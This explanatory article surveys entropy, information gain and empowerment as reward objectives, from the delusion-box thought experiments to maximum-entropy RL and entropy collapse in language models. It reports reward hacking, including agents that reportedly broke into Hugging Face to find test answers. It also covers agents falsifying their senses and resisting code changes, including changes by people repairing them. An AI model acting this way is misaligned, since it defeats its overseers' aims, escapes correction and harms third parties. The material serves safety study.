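# Entropy and empowerment as objectives for AI systems

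## What it means to reward an AI for entropy

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. Some AI researchers and writers on internet forums propose rewarding an AI system for one of these quantities instead of for success at a task. They expect such a system to explore and learn without supervision, and they hope it would have less reason to cheat. How far that hope is justified depends on what the reward formula measures, because "entropy" has at least five meanings in these proposals.

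### Rewards and shortcuts

The proposals borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. An agent (a program, or a robot under a program's control) receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a new observation together with a number, the reward, and the loop starts again. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write the total as

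r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

A designer usually bases the reward on the specific task, using points in a game, for example, or the distance to a goal. Aubret and colleagues call this an extrinsic reward. It works well when almost every action earns some reward, but badly when rewards are rare. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that begins by trying random actions almost never earns a reward to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these frequently have unintended effects.

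The classic case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the computer game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

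DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets changed which policy was optimal, so the agent maximized its reward by circling. A known way to avoid this is to assign each state of the game a value, called its potential, and reward the agent only with the change in potential as it moves from one state to the next. Discounting aside, a boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave it points again on every lap.

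Behaviour like the boat's is a shortcut because it scores well on the stated objective while defeating the objective's purpose. Tampering with the reward signal, or with the sensors that feed it, is also a shortcut. Shortcuts are more commonly called reward hacking, a term that NIST, the US standards institute, applies to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces the problem to proxies. For example, developers who want helpful conversation measure user ratings, and those who want working code measure whether it passes its tests. When a system exploits a gap between the measure and the aim, its score goes up, and training makes the behaviour more likely. This can also happen outside reinforcement learning. Rogero cites models that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia on chest scans. The models learned to recognise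 scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

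Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce reward hacking. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and when the prompt included a request not to cheat. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. Systems differ widely, however. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 25 scenarios from the testing company Gray Swan. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models take shortcuts more often.

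Most work on the problem tries to improve the measure. In 2016, OpenAI suggested that agents could learn from human demonstrations or feedback, but acknowledged that these methods might have their own faults. Ten years later, Rogero reports that tests which are harder to exploit reduce the behaviour, but that more capable models have more ways to cheat on hard tasks. Rogero adds that no remedy has yet proved robust to fast-growing capabilities.

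The proposals for entropy and empowerment give the agent an intrinsic reward, which depends on its own experience or situation and not on success at any task. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. They also cite a stricter condition from Oudeyer and Kaplan, that an intrinsic reward compares pieces of information without regard to their meaning. Experts therefore don't have to write a new reward for each environment. But a pure entropy reward also has no term for people, property or harm, so the agent would treat people and property well, or avoid harm, only as a side effect.

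### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy in the information-theoretic sense is the average uncertainty of a random outcome. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

with the sum running over all possible values. The part −log₂ p(x) is the surprise of a single value, in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certainty carries none. Entropy averages these surprises, giving each the weight of its probability.

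For a fair coin, each side carries 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, and the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Tails is more surprising on this coin, but it comes up too rarely to make up for the predictable heads. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, so a reward for entropy pushes an agent towards equal probabilities. It also favours having more possible outcomes, since two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

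Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose which of two buttons to press, and a lamp then shows red or green. If each button always produces its own colour, no uncertainty remains once the button is known, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If each button produces its own colour only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is that of the 90/10 coin, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the lamp shows either colour with equal probability whichever button is pressed, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. These set-ups differ in how much the agent's choice affects the colour, but someone who watched only the lamp could not tell them apart, because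 in each one it shows red half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit.

### Curiosity as an answer to misalignment

The informal version of the proposal rewards curiosity. Forum writers have put it forward as an answer to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue what people actually want. They argue that no designer can foresee every situation that a fixed goal will meet, whereas an agent that keeps learning can adjust, much as children find out how to survive by exploring. They also argue that the agent would have a reason to keep people in existence. An agent rewarded for learning quickly does best among complex systems that it cannot yet predict, and living things are harder to predict than rocks, with intelligent ones harder still. The agent would also have no fixed target to game. For example, a boat rewarded for learning would leave the lagoon after a few laps because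 more laps would teach it nothing new.

One attraction is that curiosity can be quantified. In a rough design from the same discussions, the machine uses its sensors to build a compressed map of its current situation and predicts the result of each available action. It then gets extra reward for trying actions whose results it cannot predict with confidence, as long as the information is worth what it takes to get.

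Early commenters objected that such an AI might experiment on people, destroy them before discovering that they were interesting, prefer some other complex system, or settle for a stream of random data. Even the original proposal kept a system of punishments as a fail-safe, and one supporter hoped only to make total catastrophe less likely.

The claim about complex systems matters most for safety, and it is weak. If people are hard to predict, a curious agent has a reason to keep observing them. That does not give it a reason to leave them free or unharmed, and it may well learn more by disturbing them than by leaving them alone.

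The claim about the missing target holds for some formulas but not others, because the informal argument conflates being uncertain with learning something. Suppose the agent already knows that a coin is fair. Every toss has 1 bit of entropy but teaches the agent nothing about the coin. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent considers both equally likely. The first toss also has 1 bit of entropy, but it reveals which kind of coin it is, so every later toss has none. The mutual information between the first toss and the truth about the coin is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the trick coin. This mutual information is an information gain, the expected change in an agent's beliefs about how its environment works after an observation. A reward for information gain stops once there is nothing left to learn, but an agent rewarded for entropy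 alone could collect the full reward by tossing a fair coin all day, which is as plain a shortcut as the boat's.

### Entropy of what?

To become a reward, entropy needs a variable, and the proposals differ in which one they choose. There are five main candidates:

- Observation entropy: how varied and unpredictable the agent's sensory input is.
- Policy entropy: how random the agent's choice of action is in a given state.
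- State entropy: how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the states of its environment.
- Path entropy: how wide a spread of future trajectories lies open from the present state.
- Physical entropy: how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside, a number that grows when fuel burns or a gas spreads through a room.

Rewards for these kinds of entropy can favor very different behavior. Suppose a small robot tours a house with eight rooms in a fixed order, spending the same time in each. Its state entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight rooms, and its policy entropy is zero because it never chooses at random. If the robot is shut in a cupboard and keeps trying to move in one of four directions, picked at random with equal probability, it has 2 bits of policy entropy but no state entropy, because it can't get anywhere. If it sits still in front of a screen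 with 1,000 pixels, each independently black or white with equal probability, every frame gives it 1,000 bits of observation entropy. A reward for physical entropy would favor setting fire to the house, while a reward for path entropy would favor staying out of the cupboard and near open doors, where the most routes begin.

An argument for one of these agents therefore does not support the others. The hope that a curious AI would protect living things assumes that the AI is rewarded for learning, whereas an AI rewarded for physical entropy would treat them as fuel.

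Empowerment differs from all five because it is a mutual information. It measures the most that the agent's choice of actions could determine about what it later observes, so variety from any other source adds nothing to it. The flickering pixels add a lot of observation entropy but no empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect which ones light up. A gust of wind that might blow the robot into any room can raise path entropy by widening the range of possible futures, but it weakens the robot's control over where it ends up. A fire would leave the robot with little to control. Empowerment also depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does, so a robot standing still among open doors can have high empowerment.

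The entropy of observations is the easiest of the five for an agent to track, because doing so requires only the agent's own sensory record. For the same reason, it is the easiest to fake. An agent with a delusion box, an imagined device that rewrites its observations before they reach it, could generate all the variety it needed without observing the world any further.

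## An entropy-seeking agent that can falsify its own senses

Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the delusion box, which gives an agent control over its own inputs, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They compared four idealised agents that reason equally well but maximize different things, and argued that three of them would use the box to feed themselves false observations. The fourth, which seeks observations it cannot predict, would mostly leave the box alone. This is the best theoretical support for the hope that an entropy-seeking agent has less reason to falsify its observations, but the argument fails if the box can produce random noise.

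### The agent and the box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assumes that an unknown computer program generates its observations. It gives every possible program a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. No real computer can run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. It is useful in thought experiments because it always picks the best action given its beliefs, so any bad behaviour must come from its objective or from mistaken beliefs rather than poor planning.

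Everything that the agent has done and observed so far makes up its history, h. A utility function u(h) gives each history a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total of future scores. Ring and Orseau define the value of a history as

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o if it takes action a after history h, and hao is the history with that action and observation added. The weight w comes from a horizon function, which sets how much a score counts at each future step. The value of a history is its own weighted score plus the expected value of what follows if the agent always takes the best action.

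Ring and Orseau then put the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the inner environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to suspect it. They write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing.

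The delusion box represents any way for an agent to meet its objective by altering its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box, for a reward-seeking agent, a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into its brain's reward centre. Hibbard considers the box a natural way to extend the idea to agents with other objectives, which have no reward signal to stimulate.

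### Three agents that use the box

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to replace the reward with a constant 1. Ring and Orseau calculate when this becomes worthwhile. Let r̄ be the average reward that the agent expects if it doesn't use the box. Then, per step,

value with the box > P(DB) · 1

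value without the box < P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The agent uses the box at the latest when the first bound exceeds the second, which happens when

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. At P(DB) = 0.7, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and not using it is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. If honest behaviour earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. The agent might switch at a lower probability, because these figures assume that it earns nothing by trying a box that isn't there, and a perfect reward by behaving honestly in any world without one. An agent with a higher honest reward needs more certainty that the box exists, but exploring can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as necessary, so only a perfect honest reward would remove the incentive.

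The goal-seeking agent scores 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose a robot's goal is to receive a picture of the view from a mountain top. The climb takes ten steps, so it is worth 2⁻¹⁰. A delusion box could satisfy the goal with three steps of faked images, so trying it is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³, where P(DB) is the probability the robot assigns to the box existing. The robot prefers the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, so it would abandon the climb even if it thought the box had only a 1% chance of existing.

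The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world it has to make many mistakes before it can predict well, but it needs fewer to discover that there is a box than to learn everything behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that as soon as the agent gives more than half of its remaining weight to worlds with a box, it will program the box to output a predictable sequence. If a designer rewards an agent for understanding its environment and measures understanding by correct predictions, the agent would therefore end up looking at something like a blank screen.

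The reward-seeker needs to falsify only one number and can still observe the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them. In all three cases, the designer cared about the inner environment but wrote an objective that depends on what reaches the agent.

### Why the knowledge-seeker looks past the box

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

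u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the programs that are still consistent with the history. The score rises towards zero as the agent rules out more programs. Only the score at one fixed distance into the future counts, so the agent tries to know as much as possible by then. To do this it chooses actions that maximize the entropy of its observations, because an observation that it could have predicted with certainty rules nothing out.

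A small example shows why the box is of little use to this agent. Suppose the agent considers eight worlds equally likely, and four of them contain a delusion box, each with a different inner environment behind it. The agent programs the box to produce a chosen signal. If the signal arrives, the agent can rule out the four worlds without a box, and ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/2. Further signals achieve nothing, because all four remaining worlds would deliver whatever the agent had programmed. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, it can find out which of the four worlds it is in, and ρ(h) falls to 1/8. Its utility is then −1/8, which is better than the −1/2 it can get from the box.

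Orseau gives the intuition in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI. An agent can't surprise itself with information it planted, because it already knows what it planted. Orseau suspects, but isn't sure, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial objective with this property. He also warns against confusing knowledge-seeking with learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that aim could make its predictions perfect by jumping into a trap where its observations never change.

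Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. They claim in their fourth statement only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, which leaves room for occasional use, such as the first test signal in the example. The statement also concerns an agent that already knows its environment and can foresee what it will observe. Its score still depends on ρ(h), the weight of the worlds that a learner without that knowledge could not yet rule out. In effect, the agent knows in advance which experiments would teach such a learner most. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run, but they do not prove it. Their arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs either, as Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

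### When the environment can change the agent's code

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing can damage them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which scores 1 for every step when its code is still the original.

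Ring and Orseau examine a simplified case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeker's code with that of a "simpleton", which repeats a single action forever and programs the box to output zero. The reward-seeker can use the box to collect a perfect reward while its code is intact, and loses that reward as soon as its code changes. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's is, and they conclude that the same policy is best for both. They again argue this for agents that already know their environment, and expect learning agents to come close.

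An agent with a perfect fake reward would therefore still have a reason to prevent anyone from changing its code, including people who wanted to repair it. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways the goal-seeker might reach a safe state in which to use the box. The prediction-seeker needs information about the world to stay safe, but gathering that information leads to prediction errors. If the environment once deleted a survival agent's code for a step after a certain action, the agent may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

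The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its code, since a simpleton learns nothing. But staying intact is not enough for a high score, because it must also keep finding observations it did not expect. Ring and Orseau conclude that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent, and that it may be the most suitable of the four as a basis for artificial general intelligence.

That recommendation rests on the agent pursuing its objective as designed, which doesn't guarantee that it would be safe. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that knowledge-seekers may still take unintended instrumental actions, which help an agent achieve its objective but which its designers did not want. His examples for AI agents in general include spying on, deceiving and manipulating people. A knowledge-seeker that ignores the box has more reason to do such things in the real world than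 an agent that is satisfied with fake observations.

Hibbard also objects that knowledge-seeking is too specialised, because designers will usually want an AI to do something other than learn. He proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He judges how they are from what he believes about them, so a false picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him. An agent built this way could have almost any goal its designers can describe using the model, and it would have a reason to avoid the box because false inputs would make the model worse. Hibbard's 2012 paper supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

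### Noise as false knowledge

The argument for the knowledge-seeker assumes that the agent knows what its program will make the box produce. In his 2015 book, Hibbard adds the condition that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Under that condition, an agent that cannot fully predict its environment may prefer real observations. A source of true randomness in the box would remove this reason to prefer them.

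Suppose the agent programs the box to show it a series of fair coin flips. The agent considers some programs that would produce each possible series. Each flip rules out programs with about half of the remaining weight, so 20 flips reduce ρ(h) by a factor of about a million. By its own measure the agent has learned a lot, but it has learned only which series came up and nothing about the inner environment.

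A pseudorandom number generator would not have this effect on an ideal agent, which could compute its output in advance. A real agent has limited computing power and may be unable to predict the output, even if it started the generator itself. The condition on the box is harder to meet for such an agent.

In the MIRI interview, Orseau acknowledges that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. Elsewhere, even without a box to falsify its senses, it might stare at a detuned television forever, and Orseau accepts that one could call this self-delusion. Surprise is a reliable sign of learning in a deterministic world, because the agent fails to predict only what it doesn't yet know. With real randomness, such as a fair coin, the agent can keep being surprised without learning anything.

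### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proposed a new agent for worlds with randomness. It maximizes information gain, whereas the earlier design maximizes entropy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives both definitions in the same notation. Each agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment and a weight for each. Averaging the hypotheses' predictions by weight gives the agent's overall prediction, ξ. The two agents then choose actions to maximize

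entropy-seeking value = expected value of −log₂ ξ(future observations)

information-seeking value = expected value of (entropy of the weights before − entropy of the weights after)

where ξ takes account of the history so far and of the actions that the agent plans. The first quantity is the average surprise of what the agent will observe up to its horizon. The second is the amount by which the agent expects to become less uncertain about which hypothesis is true. The utility −ρ(h) from 2011 has no logarithm, but it shares the weakness of the first formula because it also rises whenever something improbable happens.

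Leike also writes the information-seeking value as an average over the hypotheses, each with its weight:

information-seeking value = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ)

Here w(ν) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ν's predictions are from the overall prediction ξ. An experiment therefore has value when the hypotheses disagree about its result. If they all predict that the result is a fair coin flip, they agree with ξ and the value is zero.

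The information-seeking value is the mutual information between the observations and the true hypothesis. It therefore equals the entropy-seeking value minus the noise, which is the average entropy the observations would still have if the agent knew that hypothesis.

Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which plays a high or a low tone. The first always plays the low tone, and the agent knows this. The second always plays the same tone, but the agent doesn't know which and considers both equally likely. For the third, a fair coin toss before each press decides the tone, and the agent knows that too. The table shows the result of pressing one button n times.

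| Button | Possible sequences of tones | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tone | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Unknown but fixed tone | 2, equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Coin flip | 2ⁿ, equally likely | n bits | 0 bits |

For a single press, the entropy-seeker is indifferent between the second and third buttons, since each gives 1 bit. Over ten presses, the second button still gives only 1 bit in total, while the third, which flips a coin, gives 10. Pressing the second button once and the third nine times also gives 10 bits, but the agent has no reason to prefer this plan. It may therefore never find out which tone the second button plays. The information-seeker must press the second button once to get the only bit available to it. After that, every button has zero value under its objective, which no longer determines what it does.

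An information-seeker may also study a coin for a while if it isn't sure the coin is fair. Suppose it thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. The first toss has an entropy of 0.88 bits but an expected information gain of only about 0.15 bits. The agent keeps learning from further tosses, but its total expected gain can't exceed 1 bit, its initial uncertainty about the coin. The entropy-seeker would keep collecting at least 0.47 bits of entropy per toss indefinitely.

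A delusion box with a source of random noise works like the third button. Once the agent knows how the box works, its remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions about the noise, so watching it brings no information gain. This answers the problem that Hibbard's condition raises and agrees with Orseau and colleagues' finding that their agent does not treat noise as information.

Whether information-seeking fixes the problem also depends on the agent's hypotheses. As Leike notes, the entropy-seeking and information-seeking values coincide if every hypothesis is deterministic. An information-seeker that assumed nothing was random would treat each coin flip as evidence about a hidden rule, and could become as fixated on the coin as the entropy-seeker. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity only relative to a choice of hypotheses and their prior weights. The designer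 still has to choose these, despite no longer having to specify a task.

### When the environment can end

The entropy formula can go wrong even without random noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that uses AIXI's prior weights, under which some programs stop without producing another observation. The probabilities of all possible next observations can then add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the environment ends.

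In their example, the agent considers two environments equally likely and has two actions, α and β. Action α produces a 0 in the first environment and a 1 in the second, but in both cases it works only 10% of the time. Otherwise the environment ends. Action β produces a 0 in both environments 50% of the time, and otherwise the environment ends. Only α can show the agent which environment it is in. After α, the agent gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.05 each, so the formula gives

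2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.432

After β, the agent gives 0 a probability of 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5. The agent prefers β, although β can't teach it anything about which environment is real. The formula counts uncertainty about whether there will be another observation as if it were knowledge.

Leike and Hutter's remedy is to normalise the probabilities, which means scaling them up so that they add to 1. After α, 0 and 1 then have a probability of 1/2 each, and the entropy is 1 bit. After β, 0 is certain and the entropy is zero, so the agent chooses α. But the normalised formula treats another observation as guaranteed, so it ignores the risk of ending the environment. In this example, the agent's choice ends the environment 90% of the time, compared with 50% for β.

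### What the agents eventually learn

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved the first mathematical guarantee for a knowledge-seeker, covering the entropy-seeking design with certain horizon functions. Leike and Hutter report that both kinds of knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of each agent's actions approaches the best possible under its own objective. AIXI lacks such a guarantee because it seeks reward and may stop exploring too early, whereas a knowledge-seeker never has to choose between exploring and earning its reward.

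Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, even in random environments. They show that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, and report toy experiments in which it behaved as expected. The entropy-seeker does not work well in random environments, because noise distracts it from working out which environment it is in.

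These guarantees concern the long run and do not limit the damage an agent might do while it learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) warn in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring thoroughly enough to guarantee optimal behaviour everywhere can destroy or disable the agent itself.

Researchers have also used information gain to improve agents that seek ordinary rewards. Lattimore's BayesExp agent calculates how much it expects to learn by exploring. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for a while. Otherwise it pursues reward. Leike and Hutter explain that BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that explores at random moments, with a probability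 that depends on the expected information gain and eventually falls to zero.

Neither design keeps the knowledge-seeker's resistance to the delusion box. Both agents use information gain to decide when to explore but otherwise pursue reward, so Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward-seeker applies to them. More thorough exploration could even help them find the box. The knowledge-seeker resists the box because knowledge is its whole objective, but an agent that also has to do useful work for people needs more than knowledge as its objective.

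No real computer can run any of these ideal agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approximate either knowledge-seeker by improving its answer step by step, but there would be no way to tell when the answer was good enough. Engineers have to replace the sum over all possible programs with an estimate of novelty or surprise that is easier to compute, and that estimate may again fail to separate information from noise.

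## Entropy and curiosity rewards in trained agents

Engineers have trained agents with three rewards that a computer can calculate, unlike those of the ideal knowledge-seekers. An agent gets the first for acting randomly, the second for spreading its time evenly over the states of its environment, and the third for failing to predict what it sees next. All three can improve exploration, but none measures learning directly, so an agent can also get them from randomness or surprise that teaches it nothing.

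### Random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps the task reward and adds a bonus for policy entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built an algorithm for controlling robots and simulated bodies on this idea. At each step the agent earns

r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s))

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and H(π(·|s)) is the policy entropy in that state. The temperature α sets how much task reward a unit of entropy is worth. At α = 0, only the task counts.

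The best policy under this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total reward and entropy the agent expects if it takes the action. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. An ordinary agent would always take the better one. A maximum-entropy agent takes it 73% of the time at α = 1, over 99.9% of the time at α = 0.1, and 52% of the time at α = 10.

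Soft actor-critic trains two kinds of neural network, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that chooses actions. The agent acts and stores each experience in a memory. The program then draws a batch of past experiences and adjusts the critic, so that its estimate for each action moves towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows. It then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and repeats the process. The critic's estimates include future entropy, so the agent also favours situations where it can vary its actions without losing much reward.

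Soft actor-critic did about as well as its competitors on easy simulated tasks and much better on hard ones. DDPG, an established algorithm with a deterministic policy, made no progress with a simulated ant or humanoid. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that a real four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps.

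The method is sensitive to the balance between the two terms. When Haarnoja and colleagues made the task reward too small relative to the entropy bonus, the policy became almost uniform and ignored the task. When they made it too large, the agent learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and settled on a poor solution. The right balance differed from task to task. The later version of the algorithm therefore sets a minimum for the average entropy and adjusts α automatically to meet it.

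The entropy bonus helped the agent find a good policy, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that a trained agent could score higher if they removed the randomness and used its average action instead.

### Robustness and its conditions

An agent that has practised several ways of doing a task can fall back on another when one stops working. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) makes this intuition precise. In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging place to move the hole. For small shifts, agents trained with and without an entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Neither agent could cope with larger shifts.

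Their first theorem concerns errors in the reward. If a policy gives every action some probability, its score under the maximum-entropy objective equals the lowest total reward it could earn if an adversary replaced the reward function with one that is not too far below the original for any action.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that the result may be useful when designers misspecify the reward, and they cite OpenAI's article on the boat race as an example. The theorem would give little protection in that case. A designer who wanted the boat to finish the course would place almost no value on circling in the lagoon, far less than the game awarded in points. With a modest entropy bonus, the boat would probably still circle, only less regularly. With a very large bonus, it would stop circling but steer at random, and so would still not win the race.

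A second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to actions, such as a new obstacle, and it has stricter conditions. To do well on a reward r under such changes, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action)

T is the number of steps in an episode, and r must be positive. The logarithm makes very low rewards matter more and very high ones less. The entropy term favours states where the result of an action is already uncertain, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. Calculating this term requires knowledge of the environment, unless all states are equally random. The theorem covers a wider range of changes when the policy's entropy is higher, so the protection is only substantial if α is fairly large.

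### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the policy entropy at position t as

Hₜ = −Σ π(v | q, o₍<t₎) log π(v | q, o₍<t₎)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, q is the question, and o₍<t₎ is what the model has written so far.

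Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that in many such runs policy entropy drops early and keeps falling towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the agent stopped exploring.

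Entropy collapses through a feedback loop. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A half the time and by method B the other half, which gives 1 bit of entropy. If A works slightly more often, training increases its share. At 90% the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. The model then tries B only once in a hundred attempts, so training has few chances to reinforce B, even if B works better on harder problems. Similar attempts also tend to get the same score, which gives training fewer differences to learn from. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes theoretical work that links collapse to lower final performance in this way.

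*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens in above-average answers as the main cause of entropy collapse. How far entropy falls depends on the limit on how much one update may change the policy, how often training reuses answers from an older version of the model, and how diverse the training problems are.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) proposes controlling entropy through the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage (how much better than average the answer turned out). Rewarding an already likely token concentrates the policy further, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. The proposed method limits the updates that would reduce entropy most. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that this method divides tokens too crudely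 into two groups and may suppress tokens that are informative for exploration.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* instead balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it by rescaling them. On six mathematical benchmarks, with two base models, this method did better than the alternatives tested. It aims to keep entropy stable, because too much is also harmful. *What Broke & Why* describes high-entropy output as exploratory but incoherent, and its log includes an entropy explosion as well as a collapse.

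### Models that improve by becoming more certain

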